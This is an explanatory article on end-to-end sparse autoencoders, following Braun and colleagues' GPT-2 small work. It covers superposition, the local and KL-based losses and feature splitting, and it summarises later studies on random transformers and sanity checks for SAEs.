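# End-to-end sparse autoencoders: finding the features that account for a language model's performance

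## What does a sparse autoencoder do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a larger one. When applied to a language model, it takes the vector of numbers that the model produces for one word at one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or an apostrophe. SAEs are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers.

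The standard SAE learns its list of features by copying the vectors as accurately as it can. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (May 2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed instead learning the list that leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and this aim produces a different list.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Braun and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It first turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a bank of simple units called neurons, processes each token's vector separately.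 Both add their results to the token's vector.

The running total is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so a contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds a vector that cancels it (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). After the last layer, the model converts the total into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

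An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand activations at every layer. SAEs usually work on the residual stream, because all the information that later layers receive about the text so far comes through it. They can also work on the outputs of attention or of the MLP.

### Superposition

Reading an activation one number at a time tends to fail. Many MLP neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, the individual numbers have no special status. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would behave identically with completely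 different coordinates.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, or more generally dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks that had to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

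The trick works because concepts are rare, as an even smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose a single number $h$ carries two concepts, the first adding 1 to it and the second subtracting 1. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU($h$) detects the first concept and ReLU($-h$) detects the second. These readings are exact unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel and both readings are zero. If each concept occurs independently on 5% of tokens, both are present on one token in 400. High-dimensional spaces have even more room for extra concepts, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

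Researchers now dispute how mixed single neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (each sign of a neuron's activation) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both results concern MLP neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, so interpreting it still requires a way to find meaningful directions.

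If superposition holds, the list must contain more directions than the activation has dimensions. This rules out methods such as principal component analysis, which can return at most one direction per dimension. Mathematicians call such a list overcomplete, and SAE researchers call it a dictionary. Each entry is a feature, which consists of a direction in activation space and the strength at which it is active on a given token. The SAE learns these features, and they may or may not match the model's own variables, which are the quantities the model computes with.

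### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $a$ and works out a strength for every feature:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e)$$

The matrix $W_e$ has one row per feature, and each row acts as a pattern to match against the activation. The bias $b_e$ shifts the threshold at which each feature switches on. ReLU then sets every negative result to zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength.

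The decoder adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{a} = b_d + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1, and $b_d$ is a constant offset. For GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues used dictionaries of 46,080 features, or 60 for each dimension of the residual stream.

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions and the biases while the language model itself stays fixed. The standard recipe minimises what Braun and colleagues call the local loss, because it involves only the layer where the SAE sits:

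$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction; its average over tokens is the mean squared error (MSE). The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a weight $\phi$ that the researcher chooses. A larger $\phi$ switches more features off and makes the reconstruction worse. Without the penalty, an overcomplete dictionary could reproduce activations very well by using many features at once, and training would not favour a readable description.

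The penalty is also why the directions must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every strength, double the length of every direction and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues normalise their dictionary for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

For example, suppose an activation has three dimensions, $a = (-1.0, -1.75, 1.2)$, and the dictionary has four features. The biases are zero. Each row of the encoder equals the direction of its feature, an arrangement that Cunningham and colleagues also used.

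| Feature | Direction | Match with $a$ | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1.75 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Features 3 and 4 are active. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = 1.2 \times (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 \times (-0.6, -0.8, 0) = (-1.2, -1.6, 1.2)$$

The reconstruction differs from the activation by $(0.2, -0.15, 0)$, so the squared error is $0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625$. Two features are enough to approximate the activation, even though all three of its numbers are nonzero, because feature 4 points in roughly the same direction as the activation's first two coordinates.

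A different encoder could reconstruct this activation perfectly by using three features instead of two, with feature 1 at 0.3125, feature 3 at 1.2 and feature 4 at 2.1875. For this activation, the solution with the lowest loss uses three features when $\phi$ is below 0.25 and two when $\phi$ is moderately above 0.25.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strengths of active features, which is known as shrinkage. At $\phi = 0.4$, the same two features are on, but the strengths with the lowest total loss are 1.0 and 1.8 instead of 1.2 and 2.0, and the squared error rises to 0.1425. Shrinkage is one reason why later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher picks the number of active features directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the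 feature stays off, and it penalizes the number of active features instead of their strengths.

### L0, alive features, cross-entropy and KL divergence

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In the worked example it is 2. For GPT-2 small, an L0 near 768 would defeat the purpose, because describing an activation would take about as many features as the activation has numbers.

A dictionary with a low L0 can still use many features overall, because different tokens can use different features. Researchers therefore also count the alive features, which are those that activate at least once over a large sample of text. Braun and colleagues used 500,000 tokens. The remaining features are dead. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which roughly 12 million were alive. They also report that up to 90% of the features in very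 wide dictionaries can be dead when training includes nothing to prevent it.

To measure an SAE's effect on the language model, researchers replace the activation $a$ with the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, run the remaining layers, and compare the predictions with the text using cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. GPT-2 small scored 3.139 on the evaluation text that Braun and colleagues used, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 23 for the right token. The usual measures of how much performance an SAE explains, including loss recovered, are based on how much cross-entropy rises after the replacement.

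KL divergence compares the two sets of predictions with each other and leaves the true next token out of it. For an original distribution $p$ and a changed one $q$ over the vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

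Cross-entropy and KL divergence can give conflicting results on a single token. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and inserting the SAE changes these to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the text contains the first candidate, cross-entropy rises by 0.15. If it contains the second, cross-entropy falls by 0.41, and the altered model scores better than the original. The KL divergence is about 0.027 in either case. Someone who wants to explain the model as it is, including its mistakes, has reason to care about KL divergence because it compares the altered model with the original.

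### From sparse coding to the end-to-end proposal

Describing data as a sum of a few elements from an overcomplete dictionary is an older idea than language models. Cunningham and colleagues treat their problem as sparse dictionary learning, citing 1997 work by Olshausen and Field. Between 2015 and 2018, several groups applied sparse coding to word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied it to the residual stream of a transformer.

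Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced SAEs to this line of work in a December 2022 interim report, which used them to recover the known components of artificial data. In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. On an automated measure of interpretability, the features scored higher on average than single coordinates or principal components, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. One feature fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" coming next. Shu and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024.

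These dictionaries were trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so they may reproduce activations well and still not show what the model uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat it as a separate question whether an explanation built on such features identifies computations that the original model uses. In the worked example, the squared error was 0.04 for the first coordinate and 0.0225 for the second. If later layers ignored the first coordinate and depended heavily on the second, the larger error would be harmless, while the smaller one might change the prediction. The local loss would be the same, because it includes nothing about later layers.

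Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it matters for explaining the model's behaviour on its training distribution. They proposed training for this directly, by replacing the reconstruction error with the KL divergence of the final predictions. Tamkin and colleagues had already trained sparse features through a model's output in 2023, using "codebooks", a close relative of dictionaries. But to get adequate performance they had to train the language model's own weights at the same time, so they ended up with a different model. Braun and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained only the SAE.

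## Why can accurate reconstruction miss what the model uses?

An SAE trained only on the local loss, called a local SAE, gets no information about which reconstruction errors harm the model's performance, because that loss ignores later layers. This would not matter if the SAE reconstructed activations perfectly. Braun and colleagues also accept that a local SAE would find all of a model's features, including the functionally important ones, if the model built its activations from a small, finite set of them. Their argument concerns an SAE that has too few features, or can use too few at a time, to capture everything.

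### From squared error to KL divergence

Let $e = a - \hat{a}$ be the reconstruction error on one token. The squared error is then $e \cdot e$.

The effect on the predictions depends on the rest of the model. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, a table of derivatives with one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate changes. If the error is small, replacing $a$ with $\hat{a}$ changes the logits by about $u = -Je$. From the definition of softmax, the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$ is

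$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \ln \sum_t p_t \exp(u_t) - \sum_t p_t u_t$$

For small $u$, the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_t p_t u_t^2 - \Big(\sum_t p_t u_t\Big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\, u$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting $u = -Je$ gives

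$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top M e, \qquad M = J^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J$$

So the squared error weights all directions equally, while the KL divergence weights them by $M$. An error that raises every logit by the same amount gets no weight, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An error in a direction that $J$ maps to zero also gets no weight, however large the error is. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, call the gap between the two measures an "objective-metric mismatch". They did not compute $M$, because that requires a Jacobian for every activation, which takes a lot of compute in a language model. End-to-end training avoids this computation by measuring the change in the predictions directly.

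The approximation holds only for small errors. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives that the part it leaves out grows with the cube of the error's length. For the earlier example, in which probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 became 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.024 and the true KL divergence is 0.027. If the logit changes are four times as large, the formula gives 0.39 and the true value is 0.51. In a real model, the discrepancy can be larger because $J$ changes with the activation.

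The local formula can still help predict the effect of large changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the same expansion to score how strongly each input token influences a prediction. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, zeroing out the top-scoring tokens lowered the log-probability of the correct next word by an average of 1.32, compared with 0.26 for random tokens. This evidence is indirect because the test involved input tokens, not errors in the middle of the model.

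### An example with two directions

Suppose an activation varies independently along two perpendicular directions, A and B, and $M$ gives each direction its own weight. An SAE that drops one direction replaces the activation's coordinate along that direction with its average value.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 9 | 1 |
| Weight in $M$ | 0.01 | 4 |
| Squared error if dropped | 9 | 1 |
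| Approximate KL divergence if dropped | 0.045 | 2 |

Dropping a direction adds its variance to the MSE, so an SAE that can keep only one direction minimises the MSE by keeping A, even though keeping B would preserve the predictions far better. The formula is inaccurate for a KL divergence as large as 2, but the directions rank the same way when the errors are small. If the SAE leaves 1% of the variance unexplained in each direction, A contributes 0.09 to the squared error and B contributes 0.01, but A contributes 0.00045 to the KL divergence and B contributes 0.02.

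The sparsity penalty has the same bias. If a token has coordinates 3 along A and 1 along B, and the dictionary has one feature for each direction, the solution with the lowest local loss switches off B when the penalty weight $\phi$ reaches 2 and A when it reaches 6. Between those values, the SAE represents only A. With the approximate KL divergence in place of the squared error, A switches off at $\phi = 0.03$ and B at $\phi = 4$, so the SAE represents only B in between.

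These numbers are invented, and the algebra does not show how often high variance and low effect go together in a real model. There is evidence that local SAEs find directions that matter. Braun and colleagues report that Cunningham and colleagues found a model's output to be more sensitive to changes along SAE features than along principal components. But Braun and colleagues also cite Marks and colleagues (2024), who found that a significant part of the causal effects they measured passed through the reconstruction error and not through the SAE's features. An error's size is also a poor guide to its harm. Zaher and colleagues cite Gurnee's (2024) finding that SAE errors can raise a model's loss several times as much as random errors of equal size.

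### Feature splitting

Fine distinctions in the text can also use up a limited dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic observed that when they trained larger and sparser dictionaries, one feature was often replaced by several more specific ones, an effect they called feature splitting. Braun and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary could hold a separate feature for every activation in the data. It would reconstruct everything with one active feature per token but would be no simpler than the data.

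A small calculation shows why the local loss encourages splitting. Suppose the activation on the word "by" is (3, 1) in "led by" and (3, −1) in "goes by". The first coordinate marks the word and the second marks the context. The table compares three dictionaries, ignoring shrinkage.

| Dictionary | Active features per token | Sum of strengths | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for "by" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
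| One feature for "by" and one for each context | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| One feature for each phrase | 1 | 3.16 | 0 |

The dictionary with one feature for each phrase has the lowest local loss at every $\phi$ up to 6, even after allowing for shrinkage. Its two features point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Splitting "by" into two features is wasteful only if later layers ignore the second coordinate. In that case a single feature leads to the same predictions, so training on the output doesn't favor the split. If later layers use the coordinate, training on the output can also produce the split.

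Braun and colleagues compared a local SAE with an e2e+downstream SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The e2e+downstream SAE is an end-to-end SAE also trained to keep the activations at later layers close to the originals. Its features for "by" and "from" fire in a broad range of contexts, while the local SAE has separate features for phrases such as "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "Directed by" and "step-by-step". Similarly, a group of features for "at" contains 19 from the local SAE and 11 from the e2e+downstream SAE. One of the 19 is for phrases such as "presented at".

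The e2e+downstream dictionary is finer than the local SAE's in at least one group of features, which fire mostly on the marker between documents and on line breaks. This group contains 48 e2e+downstream features and only 2 local ones. Braun and colleagues chose these groups from a two-dimensional map of the features, so the counts are illustrations. However, their measurements of similarity between neighbouring features also suggest more splitting in local SAEs.

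### The direction of largest variance at layer 10

GPT-2 small has a real direction that resembles direction A. Braun and colleagues noticed a region on the map of layer 10 features with 593 features from the local SAE and 2 from the e2e+downstream SAE. They found no common theme in the text that activates these features, but the features all point away from the first principal component, the direction in which the model's activations vary most.

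This direction is nearly the same as that of the unusually large activations GPT-2 small produces at the first token of a text. Smaller outliers appear at the markers between documents.

To test whether this direction matters, Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every position except the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than doing the same for any of the other top 30 principal components. By comparison, inserting either SAE at this layer raised cross-entropy by 0.12 to 0.14.

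The local SAE nevertheless reproduced the component faithfully. In the e2e+downstream SAE, the correlation between the original and reconstructed components was 0.996 at the first position and 0.262 elsewhere, so this SAE lost most of the information only where the test had shown that the exact value barely matters.

The case supports the argument, but it has limits. The 593 features are less than 2% of the local SAE's roughly 33,000 alive features, and some are interpretable on their own, so they may also carry other information. The direction's high variance probably comes largely from the outliers at the first position, which the test left unchanged. The test also replaced one naturally occurring value with another, so it does not show that the model would tolerate arbitrary values.

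### SAEs trained on random transformers

If a local SAE can capture structure in the text that the model does not use, it might produce plausible features even from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token on the original models and on three kinds of random model:

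- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector in place of each input token, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

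They scored interpretability automatically. One language model described each feature from the text that activated it. A language model was then given examples with certain tokens marked and used the description to check whether the marks were correct. The trained and random models received similar scores in many settings, though the gap between them was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. The control scored near chance. The reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control.

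Features from random models tended to fire on one specific token, which makes them easy to describe. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fired on "trainers" whether the word meant people or sports shoes. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured how widely features fired across tokens and found that this measure distinguished trained models from random ones, which the average interpretability score did not.

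They suggest that the sparse structure may come from the text. If an input is a sum of a few directions from a long list, multiplying it by a random matrix produces a sum of equally few new directions, which an SAE can find. In their experiments with artificial data, random networks sometimes appeared to make the structure sparser. They don't determine which effect explains the results in transformers.

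Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They note two results that show a clearer difference. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were much better at extracting structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

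The study supports the concern about local SAEs, but it does not test end-to-end training as a remedy, because all of its SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations. Loss recovered could not help with the comparison, since a random transformer predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. An end-to-end SAE could still be trained to preserve a random model's output. Its features would matter for that output and might still receive good interpretability scores, even though the output would be meaningless.

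### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with a target L0 of 20 and 3,200 features, as many as there were directions.

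When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all among the most common. Capturing common directions reduces squared error the most, because with the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none, although those three still explained about 67% of the variance.

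The failure depends on the SAE's design as well as the loss. Classical results also show that many different dictionaries can fit the same data under weak conditions, so a good fit does not guarantee the right dictionary.

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. A "frozen decoder" keeps its feature directions at their random starting values. A "soft-frozen decoder" lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. A "frozen encoder" keeps the random patterns that determine when features fire. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

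| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a review's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

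Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder also leaves room for learning, because a direction kept at a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.691, but probing accuracy was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. Evidently, an SAE can achieve much of its performance on these tests without learning its directions freely.

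None of these SAEs was trained end to end. The artificial data didn't come from a model, so there was no model output to preserve or to make some directions matter more than others. With the real models, Korznikov and colleagues measured cross-entropy and KL divergence after inserting the SAEs, and the soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that an SAE, even one trained end to end, has found the model's own variables. One could test this more directly by training an end-to-end SAE with random, frozen directions and measuring how much worse it performs than one that can learn them.

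## How does end-to-end training work?

An end-to-end SAE (e2e SAE) has the same encoder, dictionary and sparsity penalty as a local SAE, and differs only in how the reconstruction is scored during training.

### One training step

Each training step runs the language model twice on the same texts. The first run is unmodified and produces the activation $a^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ and the output distribution $y$ for every token. The SAE then reconstructs the activation as $\hat a^{(l)}$. The second run replaces $a^{(l)}$ with $\hat a^{(l)}$ and continues through the remaining layers to produce a new output distribution $\hat y$.

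```
for each batch of texts:
    a, y  = model(texts)            # activation at layer l, output distribution

    c     = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)       # feature strengths
    a_hat = b_d + sum_i c_i d_i     # reconstruction

    y_hat = remaining_layers(a_hat)

    loss  = KL(y_hat, y) + phi * sum_i c_i      # averaged over tokens
    change W_e, b_e, d and b_d to lower the loss
    # the model's own weights never change
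```

Training lowers the loss using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the SAE's parameters. The gradient has to pass back through the layers after the SAE, because the reconstruction affects the predictions only through those layers. The model is frozen, so training doesn't change its weights, but the gradient can still pass through these layers.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction, leaving out the sparsity penalty. In a local SAE, $g = 2(\hat a - a)$, so it depends only on the reconstruction error. In an e2e SAE, if the original distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the gradient is

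$$g = J^\top(\hat y - y)$$

Here $J$ is again the Jacobian of the logits, but evaluated at the reconstruction. In the earlier example, inserting the SAE changed the probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so $\hat y - y$ is $(-0.1, 0.1, 0)$. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first candidate's logit and lowers the second's.

Once $g$ reaches the SAE, both kinds of training use it in the same way. For an active feature with direction $d_i$ and strength $c_i$,

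$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = d_i \cdot g + \phi$$

Strengthening a feature therefore lowers the loss only if moving the reconstruction along $d_i$ reduces the first term by more than $\phi$ per unit of strength. If a direction has no effect on the logits, $d_i \cdot g$ is zero in an e2e SAE, and the penalty reduces the feature's strength to zero. A local SAE can keep the same feature because the feature reduces the squared error. In practice, training changes the encoder, which sets strengths for all tokens, so a feature's average effect over many tokens determines whether training strengthens or weakens it.

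A feature can lower the loss by helping the model predict a word much later in the text, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. This is because the second run replaces the activations throughout the text, and attention carries information from each token to later ones.

### The end-to-end loss

Let $L$ be the number of layers in the model and $a^{(k)}$ the activation after $k$ of them have run. Let $f^{(k)}$ be the computation of the $k$th layer, with the last one, $f^{(L)}$, also including the conversion to logits. The second run is then

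$$\hat a^{(k)} = f^{(k)}\big(\hat a^{(k-1)}\big) \ \text{ for } l < k < L, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f^{(L)}(\hat a^{(L-1)})\big)$$

and the loss that Braun and colleagues minimise is

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes an SAE for changing the model's predictions, and the second is the same L1 penalty as in the local loss. The weight $\phi$ equals $\lambda/768$ in GPT-2 small, where $\lambda$ is a number the researcher chooses and 768 is the size of the activation. Braun and colleagues divided by the size in the hope that the same $\lambda$ would suit models of different sizes, but did not explore this in detail.

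The order of the two distributions matters little when they are close. In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.027 with the original distribution first and 0.029 with the altered one first. For small changes in the logits, both orders give approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} e^\top M e$.

End-to-end training also works with other ways of enforcing sparsity. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained e2e TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token. These need no sparsity penalty, so the loss is just the KL divergence.

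### Adding the later layers

Two different activations can lead to the same prediction. Braun and colleagues worried that an e2e SAE might therefore learn a feature that triggers a later-layer operation the model normally doesn't use, or uses for something else. The predictions would match the original model's, but the features would describe a computation that the original model does not perform.

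A model with two coordinates shows how this could happen. Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$, the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, and the prediction depends only on the second. The original model goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. If the dictionary has one feature for each coordinate, the SAE could reproduce $(1, 0)$ by activating the first feature with a strength of 1. It could also output $(0, 0.5)$ by activating the second feature with a strength of 0.5. The next layer leaves $(0, 0.5)$ unchanged, so the prediction is the same, but the end-to-end loss is lower because the feature is activated less strongly.

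To discourage such shortcuts, Braun and colleagues' second method, the e2e+downstream SAE, adds a third term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{e2e+downstream}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert c \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \big\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

In the example, the shortcut has a squared error of 1 after the next layer, so it is now the worse choice unless $\phi$ is large compared with the weight on this error.

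The coefficient $\beta_l$ sets the importance of matching the later activations when the SAE is at layer $l$. Dividing it by $L-l$, the number of layers still to run, keeps the total from growing just because the SAE is early in the model. The sum has only $L-l-1$ terms because the last layer produces the prediction, which the KL divergence already covers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so an SAE placed after the first six has five later activations to match. Braun and colleagues set $\beta_l$ to 2.5 there, which gives each term a weight of $2.5/6$, or about 0.42.

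The sum starts at $l+1$, so the loss does not directly penalize the SAE for errors at its own layer. Braun and colleagues left that term out so that the SAE could "clear out" features the model does not use. For example, if the next layer erases some information from the residual stream, the SAE can drop it without changing any later activation. A reconstruction term at layer $l$ would penalize the SAE for dropping it.

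They also acknowledge that the loss terms for later layers may encourage the SAE to learn less important features. One reason is that an error at layer $l$ stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If every later layer ignores a direction, an error along that direction doesn't harm the predictions, but the loss counts it again at each later layer.

The earlier example with directions A and B shows how much this can matter. A had a variance of 9 and little effect on the predictions, while B had a variance of 1 and a large effect. Suppose the later layers add the same vectors whichever direction the SAE drops, so the error stays in the stream. The table gives the loss from dropping each direction, excluding the sparsity penalty. It uses the coefficients Braun and colleagues chose for layers 6 and 10, including their factor of 0.5 on the KL divergence in this method.

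| Loss | Dropping A | Dropping B |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.045 | 2 |
| E2e+downstream, layer 6 coefficients | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| E2e+downstream, layer 10 coefficients | 0.25 | 1.03 |

An SAE that can keep only one direction keeps A with the layer 6 coefficients, as a local SAE would, and B with the layer 10 coefficients. The table shows that an e2e+downstream SAE can behave much like a local one if $\beta$ is large, but the variances and effects are invented, so it doesn't show which case is typical of GPT-2 small. The e2e+downstream SAE that lost most of the information along the direction of largest variance was at layer 10, where $\beta$ was only 0.05.

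### The setup on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the residual stream before layers 2, 6 and 10. They number the layers from 0, so "before layer 6" means after six layers have run. For each method and layer, they trained several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ to compare a range of sparsity levels.

The training data came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each SAE trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens, in 25,000 steps of 16 samples each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the SAE, rose to 0.0005 over the first 20,000 samples and then gradually fell to a tenth of that.

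A feature that never activates gets no gradient through the ReLU, so it can stay dead for the rest of training. Some researchers resample dead features, giving them new starting values during training. Braun and colleagues did not, because they thought it was unclear how resampling affects the kinds of features an SAE finds. This was a particular concern because they were studying which features account for the model's performance.

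The coefficients are set by hand. The table shows $\beta$ and the values of $\lambda$ for nine SAEs, chosen so that the three at each position explain similar amounts of performance.

| Position | $\beta$ | $\lambda$, local | $\lambda$, e2e | $\lambda$, e2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Before layer 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 50 |
| Before layer 10 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

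The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the other terms in the loss. Before layers 2 and 6, the e2e+downstream SAEs needed a $\lambda$ about 17 to 20 times as large as the e2e SAEs, probably because the later activations added so much to the rest of the loss. Before layer 10, $\beta$ is 50 times smaller and the two $\lambda$ values are close. The settings in *Upload SAEs*, published with the e2e+downstream SAE for layer 10, also list only one later activation to match, the one just before the final layer.

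Braun and colleagues chose the SAE's design and most training settings to get the best results from local SAEs, then used the same design and settings for the other two methods. If anything, this should favour the local SAEs. To save time and money, they did much of this work on TinyStories-1M, a model with one million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They say they had not tuned the e2e+downstream loss much and that other versions would probably do better. Their examples include using a different coefficient for each later layer and including reconstruction at the SAE's own layer.

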